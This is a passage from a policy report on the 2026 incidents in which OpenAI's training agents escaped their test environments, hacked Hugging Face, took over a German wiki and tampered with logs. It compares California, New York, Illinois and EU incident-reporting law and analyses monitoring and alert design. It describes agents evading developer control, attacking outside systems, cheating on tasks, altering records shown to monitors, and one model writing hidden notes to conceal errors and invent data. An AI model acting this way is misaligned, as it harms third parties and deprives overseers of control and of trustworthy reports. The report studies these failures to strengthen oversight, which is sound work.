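They expect the last condition to be the hardest. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. But there is a reasonable argument that the condition was met, because the agents carried out unsupervised cyberattacks and evaded a developer's control, which are two of the three types of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The statute does not settle the matter, because it gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk and no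 threshold for how large the increase must be.

California's Office of Emergency Services said on 10 August that the break-in fell below the threshold, before the reports on the faked logs came out. It later argued that SB 53 does not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is right about a criminal stealing a company's customer list, but in July an AI model did the hacking, which is the type of conduct the law names.

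An incident can easily fall outside a definition that has several uncertain conditions. If a lawyer thought each of the four conditions was 70% likely to hold, and treated them as independent, the chance that all four held would be 24%. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the definition, and it has reasons to prefer to conclude that no report is required. Arnold and Llerena object that regulators often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has risen, without the information a report would supply.

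Some strict condition may be justified, because a duty to report every deceptive act would produce a very large number of minor reports. METR, which helped investigate the break-in, has found that AI models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. The state could avoid this problem without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk. For example, it could require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's systems.

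### New York and Illinois

Illinois and New York have also passed laws modelled partly on California's. The table draws on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and on *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
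| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the break-in would raise the same doubts in all three states. A shorter deadline would bring a report sooner but would not make any more incidents reportable.

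The deadline's starting point could matter more. In California the 15 days run from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the break-in on 21 July, so if the incident had qualified, a report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. But a developer that spends three weeks working out whether its model deceived it could argue that it had discovered nothing reportable until it reached a conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

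California and Illinois also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. An escaped model that was about to cause a death, but had not yet hurt anyone, would have to meet all four conditions on deception before the 24 hours began.

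The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has a section on rulemaking authority, which could let officials clarify vague terms without new legislation. Arnold and Llerena think this power is essential.

The Illinois audits add a check on developers, but they are not designed to find missed incidents. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks and published risk assessments, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate part. An auditor would review how a company says it identifies incidents, but would not have to establish whether it reported them all. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system, though Illinois bars other financial ties between the two and any payment that depends on the result.

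### What reaches the state and the public

A report under SB 53 can be short. It has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state would learn that something had gone wrong, but perhaps not how it happened or whether the developer had missed earlier warnings.

Few companies train frontier models, and a short notice about a break-in would take little time to write or read. This also weakens the usual argument for a high threshold, which is the work of handling reports. Deciding whether the law requires a notice may take longer than writing one, which is an argument for a simpler definition.

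The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. In July, an outside company, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI did.

Most of the information the states receive will stay confidential. California and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The public will see anonymised totals in a yearly report, which California must publish from 1 January 2027 and Illinois from 1 January 2029. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a company anonymous.

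California's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no count of reports received, so the first yearly report may contain the first official figure. A low number would not be surprising. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed.

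SB 53 has two other channels that might pick up what incident reports miss. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a substantial danger to the public. But both channels depend on the same definition of catastrophic risk. An employee could also report a violation of the law, but keeping quiet about an incident below the threshold is not a violation. (California's general whistleblower law still applies, and it could help if the incident broke some other law.)

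The penalty for a missed report is at most $1 million, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these developers, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers with less revenue have the same duty to report, but the section on civil penalties does not mention them.

### A wider definition in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

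- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European definition is much broader than California's. A single death qualifies even if nobody lost control of the model, and property damage can count as serious well below $1 billion. But Gomez and colleagues note that the European definition also requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. An escape that a company stopped before it caused harm would generally not count.

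Two articles require providers to report incidents that meet the definition. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and in most cases gives the provider up to 15 days to tell national authorities. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then. It would not have applied to the break-in anyway, because an internal test of hacking skill is not a high-risk product.

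Article 55 is more relevant. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The deadline is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and this category is the closest description of the July break-in in any of these texts.

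Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in. They consider the break-in reportable under the act, but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's notification does not show that the act required it, because a cautious company might report an incident without believing it had to.

Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion is plausible on the definition alone. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense. The remaining categories are property and fundamental rights. It is debatable whether stolen credentials and copied code amount to serious harm to property. If the agents had reached personal data, the incident could also meet the definition through data protection law.

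The larger dispute is about which models the duty covers. The Next Web argues that Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model it had never released. Recital 97 of the act supports a narrow reading because it says the obligations should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided that people's rights are not affected. A test that ends inside another company's servers may not meet that condition. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

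The July case was easier to fit under the act because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. If that model was already on the European market, OpenAI had a firmer reason to report. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on the disputed reading.

California and the EU thus exclude different failures. California's SB 53 covers unreleased models, but three of its four incident categories require harm that such models have not yet caused. The EU's rules count much smaller harms but may not cover models that developers test internally. If an unreleased model broke into a system but injured nobody, the incident could fall outside both laws.

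### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to find such gaps systematically. They designed their own procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten real incidents. The procedure has eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Is the incident in an excluded area, such as military use?
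3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or a loss of developer control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a wider weakness?

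The result is "escalate", "alert" (a weaker response, such as sharing information) or "discard".

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; false stories planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
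| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; a failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The "five out of ten" result comes from the researchers' own procedure, so it does not mean that existing laws would catch half of serious incidents. The researchers also chose the ten cases themselves, and nobody independent had decided beforehand which ones deserved escalation. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers.

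Two of the five escalations, for deepfakes and psychological harm, are doubtful. Gomez and colleagues say that both passed the severity test, which requires level 4 on a five-level scale, once they had grouped the individual cases. Yet they also report that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that their method cannot combine scores across categories. These statements seem to contradict each other. The most likely explanation is that the researchers judged the harms to be severe but their scale had no good way to record that, which would reveal a weakness in the scale and make the result less reliable.

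None of the same ten incidents, as the paper describes them, clearly qualifies for reporting under SB 53. The espionage campaign caused no reported deaths or billion-dollar loss, and people used the model as a tool, so it did not deceive its developer. Chatbots may have contributed to deaths, but not through a loss of control or a single event with more than 50 victims. Some of the incidents, notably those involving military systems, should not require a report from an AI developer under any sensible rule. But people might expect a law on dangerous AI to cover an event like the espionage campaign.

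The paper mistakenly says that under SB 53, stolen weights become reportable after death, bodily injury or property damage, which makes the law look slightly broader than it is. That wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections in the Labor Code. The definition that governs incident reports, in the Business and Professions Code, omits property damage. The correction strengthens the researchers' criticism. They are right that only the clause on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm.

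Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead laws to miss incidents:

- The law waits for confirmed harm, even where the danger is clear earlier.
- It assesses incidents one at a time, so small harms with a common cause never add up.
- Its thresholds are hard to apply in practice, or leave out moderate harm.
- It looks for distinct events, although some harms are continuous.

The first explains most of what happened in July. SB 53 also has the second, but correcting it would have made little difference to the break-ins of 2026, because even their combined damage was probably far below $1 billion. It matters more for the deepfakes, which users made at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour.

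The third pattern takes opposite forms in Europe and California. A European developer would have to work out which of many EU laws protect fundamental rights and how a breach of each would appear in its data. California's numerical thresholds are clear, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall well below them.

The fourth is the hardest to fix. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental health risk. There is no single event to report, and if a law treated this as a permanent emergency, regulators could not tell from the reports when the problem was getting worse. The researchers propose adapting the tolerances that banks set for fraud losses, but this requires companies to agree on what they are counting.

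The paper assesses the law as it stood in April 2026, so its ten cases do not include the break-in. Under the third criterion, a loss of developer control would trigger immediate escalation without proof of harm, so the procedure would probably have caught the break-in. However, the coding agent case received only an alert, even though the researchers also class it as a loss of control.

### Calls to change California's law

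On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it did not support until after the governor signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

That definition would cover the break-in without anyone having to argue about deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" might also extend it to some near misses. But it protects only confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that hijacked a website or deleted files without exposing anything secret. It also might not cover an escape that never reached a third party, such as the one an OpenAI team noticed in late May, when models in testing got onto the open internet.

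SB 53's reporting duty does not depend on a model's release, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a frontier model. There may be a gap early in training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that misbehaves before reaching that figure arguably doesn't count yet. In the July break-in, however, the obstacle to mandatory reporting was the type and amount of harm.

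State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener knows the bills well but isn't neutral, since he wrote both and is running for Congress partly on AI safety. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The law provides for a yearly review of how it defines "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determines the companies and models it covers. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. The review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing what developers have to report would take a separate decision by the legislature.

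When OpenAI made its request, California's legislative session had only days left, and it was unclear whether any amendment could pass in time.

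## How did the serious AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

Victims, outside researchers, journalists and the developers brought the serious AI incidents of 2026 to public attention. Often someone had seen part of the problem long before. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team noticed warning signs eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done.

### The known cases

In the table, "by" gives the latest possible date, and a dash marks a detail that is not firmly established.

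| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six smaller cases at OpenAI | From October 2025 | By 16 September | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
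| OpenAI's agents on Australia's Medicare portal | June | – | Government told on 10 September | – |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents on US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI |
| A break-in by Meta's AI | By 10 August | By 10 August | By 10 August | Meta |
| A case at Google | – | – | After a press report | Journalists |

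The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency, and those for Meta come from Snow's testimony to California legislators. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* describes how OpenAI's agents interacted with those websites "in unexpected ways". The Medicare and Google rows are the least certain. If the Medicare dates are right, the Australian government heard of the activity at least ten weeks after it happened.

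The delay between discovering an incident and disclosing it varied widely, even within one company. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after recognising it, but did not disclose the German wiki incident for weeks. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages.

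### Eight weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face case has the fullest record, because OpenAI published a dated account of it in August. During the spring, the company was training new models on tasks that each agent was supposed to do alone, often without internet access. The agents shared an internal store of software packages and began leaving notes for each other there.

The next table shows which step in the chain from trace to action failed each time.

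| Date | What there was to see | What OpenAI did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April to 25 May | Files and notes left by agents in the package store | Nothing at the time | Look |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet | A team noticed, but leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the problem | Report |
| 27 June | A security alert | Staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue | Act |
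| 4–5 July | An outage, then a second alert | Staff rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July | Recognise |
| 8–18 July | A new escape and the attack on Hugging Face | No alert appears in OpenAI's timeline | Look |
| 19–20 July | A third alert | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the attack | None, but too late |

Assigning one step to each date involves some judgment. On 27 June, for example, the responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. They may not have known that the agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, which they kept until 5 July. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after this alert.

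The discovery on 5 July was partly luck. The agents had used the store so heavily that it broke down, and staff found the intruders' accounts while restoring it. If the agents had used it less, they might have kept their access for longer.

OpenAI's response was competent by the standards of ordinary computer security. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the supplier about the flaw. But in doing so, it treated the agents' behaviour as a software fault. Agents reached the internet again within minutes of midnight on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

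OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders" who handled the July outage. Yet one team had seen message-board activity in late May and responders had described the board in June, both before the company restarted the tests. The people responsible for the response did not use this information, probably in part because of a classification error. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models choosing misaligned ways to solve hard tasks.

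### Two companies, one attack

Hugging Face itself detected the attack on its systems. Its public notice of 16 July described an attack "by an autonomous AI agent", but the company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity in its package store. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. Neither company could have identified the attacker so quickly without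 the other's evidence.

Even when an alert works, agents can do a lot of damage before people respond. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI and gained control of one of its servers.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the hack. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, writes that OpenAI was unaware of it until Hugging Face informed the company weeks later. OpenAI says that its own alert started the investigation and that the two companies made the connection together, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face. The dates fit OpenAI's version better, since only four days passed between Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's recognition, but OpenAI is also the company with the most to lose. It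 says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### Would closer monitoring have caught it?

The agents wrote over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board alone, and their written reasoning was often explicit about cheating. They tampered with some of their own logs, but on a small scale, so a lack of evidence does not explain the delay.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught all of this, including the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to its customers' use. Supporting this criticism, OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on a set of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

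A rough calculation supports this. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. If there were 30,000 agents, then 4% used the board, and a random sample of 75 runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 90,000 agents, the sample would have needed 225 runs for the same chance. Many runs were millions of words long, so no person could have read 75 of them in full, but another AI model could have searched them for signs of trouble.

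False alarms would not have been a serious obstacle in this test. A monitor that caught every participant and wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would have raised about 290 false alarms alongside 1,200 real ones. False alarms are a bigger problem in routine training, where most runs contain nothing serious and the same monitor would raise 10,000 per million runs. OpenAI's review also benefited from hindsight, because the company had tuned its monitors to find behaviour it already knew about.

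The scale of training makes it easy for nobody to check what the models are doing. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, says companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them. People can watch the scores rise without seeing how the models achieve them.

thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the episode a "colossal failure of supervision" because the model had run for days without human monitoring. That description suits the period from 8 to 18 July. It doesn't suit 27 June or 5 July, when people did look and then allowed the tests to go on. Better monitoring would probably have shortened the attack, but an alert achieves little if the person who receives it lets the test continue. thezvi gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing its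 role quickly once it knew.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two employees of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on 26 August. The terms appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*:

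- They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.
- They agreed on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked for.
- The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope, as were the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems.
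- OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.
- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

Within these limits, the investigators found that about 700 of the agents on the message board joined the attack. During its main phase, over 90% of active agents took part, although their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task. The investigators found that the agents seemed to want information about how the test was scored more than the answers themselves. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online.

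The two accounts of the logs are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 runs they examined, or about 7%, and believed these were the authoritative records. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs. The count of 96 is a minimum because the automated search missed tampering that the investigators already knew about.

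The investigators' findings depended heavily on which data OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first provided about 285 runs, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could learn little from these about agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After they objected that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 runs, selected only because the agent had touched the board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To check what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the run that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

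The investigation still had weaknesses. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. AI agents did much of the reading, and their judgment was worse than that of human researchers. The message-board records dated from 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter them, though the investigators thought it unlikely that they had done so.

The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced how they drafted and edited the report, though they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI was far more open than the law required, but the arrangement is still voluntary, and the company under investigation sets the dates and can edit the report.

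The most important gap in scope is that nobody from METR or Redwood examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June or why the observations of late May led to no action. The public therefore has independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on the company's own account of how it missed that behaviour.

### A message board on the open internet

The German case was publicly visible online. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers, and turned it into a place to swap ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding restrictions.

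A moderator noticed the pages quite early and was deleting them in June, and on 19 June one agent warned others about the clean-up and pointed them to a backup page, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. No public account suggests that the moderator knew where the pages came from or alerted OpenAI. The pages could easily have looked like spam to a volunteer, who would reasonably have deleted them. If so, the moderator didn't report an AI incident because they didn't recognise it as one.

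Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August because they were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI agents. They had no access to OpenAI's records, but about half of the usernames suggested a link with OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from cloud servers that the company sometimes uses. Agents with less obvious names, on a site without public logs, would have been much harder to identify.

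NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the original Reuters story, reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. It also cites four people who said that attempts to investigate such activity more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI says the claim that its legal team discouraged investigation is false, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without internal records.

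OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the story appeared. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this renewed questions about the company's transparency. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. In effect, OpenAI was applying its own reporting threshold, based on whether a security breach had occurred. Outsiders could not have challenged the decision not to disclose because they did not know OpenAI had made it.

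The explanation has some merit, because a company that published every odd thing its models did would bury the important ones. But the agents had used somebody else's website for months, and its owner had an obvious interest in knowing about it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and use.

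On 16 September it published a framework for such reports and six further cases. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself hidden notes to conceal errors from users and invent missing data. In another, an unreleased model inserted instructions to disregard its constraints into 27 of its own notes. Outsiders could not have found evidence of either case by searching the internet.

### What public databases can see

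Most public collections of AI incidents draw on news reports, so they can record a case only after it has passed every step of the chain and a journalist has written about it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events as AI incidents or hazards. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role in the break-in, although the break-in began on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

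Entries based on early news can also contain errors that remain until someone updates them. The entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, states that no customer data was stolen, but OpenAI's August report, available five weeks later, describes agents downloading a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

A database based on news reports could not have included the German wiki before 4 September, about four months after the activity began. It would also have lacked the six cases that OpenAI published later that month. A database that accepts reports from anyone could have included the wiki in June, but only if the moderator had recognised the pages as an AI incident and known where to report them.

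There seems to be no published estimate of how many AI incidents these databases miss. Comparing two databases that both rely on news would not give a good estimate. The wiki researchers came closer to an independent search, and the case they found was already known inside OpenAI, but one match is far too little data to calculate a total.

### Why the list cannot give the number undiscovered

Outsiders brought to light three of the eight known cases in the table, and developers at most five. These counts can't tell us what share of all serious failures developers find, because outsiders can find only failures that leave evidence outside the company, and failures that stay inside appear in the table only if the developer publishes them.

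The number of known cases depends on what counts as a case. According to Financiarul, Fortune places the Hugging Face attack among more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. That figure is second-hand and may count each affected organisation or each run separately. OpenAI says that its six published cases are a first selection, do not show how often such behaviour occurs, and do not represent the full range or severity of what its framework covers.

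Counts for the most recent months are also always incomplete, because incidents take time to become public. Suppose that ten serious incidents happen every month and that half of them take more than three months to become public. At the end of September, people would know of at most 15 of the 30 incidents since the start of July, with the fewest known from September. A chart of known incidents by date of occurrence would show a fall even though the number of incidents per month had not changed.

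The usual way to correct for reporting delays is to estimate the delay from past cases and scale up the counts for recent months. For AI incidents this would give too low a number, because the estimate uses only incidents that became public, such as the Hugging Face attack, which took five days, and the German wiki incident, which took about four months. Incidents that are never reported have no delay to measure, so the calculation leaves them out.

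## Which changes bring more failures to light, and at what cost?

The known cases show which steps of the chain failed in 2026, though nobody can count the AI failures that remain undiscovered. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends seven changes. It says governments should require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases should get an independent investigation. The law should specify what data developers must keep, and there should be more reliable ways to tell whose agent took an action. The brief also recommends piloting legal protection for companies that report early, and requiring developers to plan repairs that someone then checks.

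### Reports before anyone gets hurt

A duty to report near misses would bring to light failures, possibly many, that someone has recognised but that fall below today's reporting thresholds. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine American industries, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event, though nobody has measured the ratio for AI. At 300 to one, a regulator that now hears of one harmful event a year would hear of a near miss almost daily.

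The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wants to keep near misses out of mandatory reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that a broad reporting duty would make important reports harder to find and discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily. The forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this sharing has already improved safety at member companies, but it doesn't describe how.

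The worry about the volume of reports is weak for now. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Twenty times that number in a year would be 880 reports, less than a tenth of the number of crash reports NHTSA expects.

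The forum is right that the definition has to be precise. Wei and Heim describe American states that exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies reported nothing even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Complaints are an indirect measure, but the example suggests that companies read definitions closely. A near-miss rule for AI could therefore name specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, using credentials nobody gave it, or altering its own logs.

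Such a rule would also have to cover training and testing. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows that on 26 May agents reached the internet and wrote a file to a Hugging Face repository with a user's access token. If the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had an incident to report more than six weeks before the July break-in. A regulator might still have treated the incident as a minor software fault, as OpenAI's staff did with later signs.

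### Nine real failures among 10,000 alerts

A duty to report incidents in training achieves little if nobody monitors training. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company now requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated classifiers check every token, or word fragment, that the model processes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

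OpenAI has since started monitoring models' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals.

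Computing is only part of the cost. Suppose that 10 million sessions contain 10 serious failures, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It catches 9 failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms:

share of alerts that are real = 9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

About one alert in 1,100 is a real failure. The monitor wrongly flags only one harmless session in 1,000, but there are a million harmless sessions for every failure.

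A second review stage can remove most false alarms before they reach staff. Sidhu and colleagues describe AI companies that run a fast classifier on everything and a slower, more thorough one on whatever the first flags. In the table, the second stage keeps 90% of the real failures it receives. The last column assumes a person needs ten minutes for each alert.

| Set-up | Real failures that reach staff | False alarms that reach staff | Staff time |
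|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 10,000 | 1,670 hours |
| Second stage keeps 1% of false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 18 hours |
| Second stage keeps 20% of false alarms | 8.1 | 2,000 | 330 hours |
| First monitor catches 99% but wrongly flags 1%; second stage keeps 1% of false alarms | 8.9 | 1,000 | 170 hours |

The second stage cuts the work by 99% and loses about one more real failure. It can't catch a failure that the first monitor missed, so a developer with a good second stage should make the first monitor more sensitive, as in the last row. The third row shows what happens when the two stages make similar mistakes, which is likely if both rely on closely related models.

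False alarms also determine whether a strict rule for responding to alerts is workable. OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, staff would have had to stop the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because they had traced that day's alert to real misbehaviour. On 19 July, they would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, instead of beginning to stop them at 17:37.

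If the 10 million sessions took place in one day, a single monitor would raise an alert every nine seconds, and staff could not spend half an hour investigating each one. With the second stage, they would get about 108 alerts a day. If they failed to clear one in 20 in time, they would have to pause work about five times a day, almost always because of a false alarm. Managers would soon want to relax the rule. OpenAI reduces this problem by paging staff only for the most severe alerts, but this depends on the monitor rating severity correctly.

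### Testing the monitors and the people

These calculations assume that the developer knows what share of failures its monitor catches. It can find out by planting some, as undercover testers did at American airports. If a developer plants 100 failures and the monitor catches 90, the monitor probably catches between 82% and 95% of failures of that kind. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, along with tripwires. A tripwire might be a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use, so it should cause few false alarms.

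A better monitor would not have helped on 27 June, so developers could also plant alerts to test whether responders pause the work when the rules say they should.

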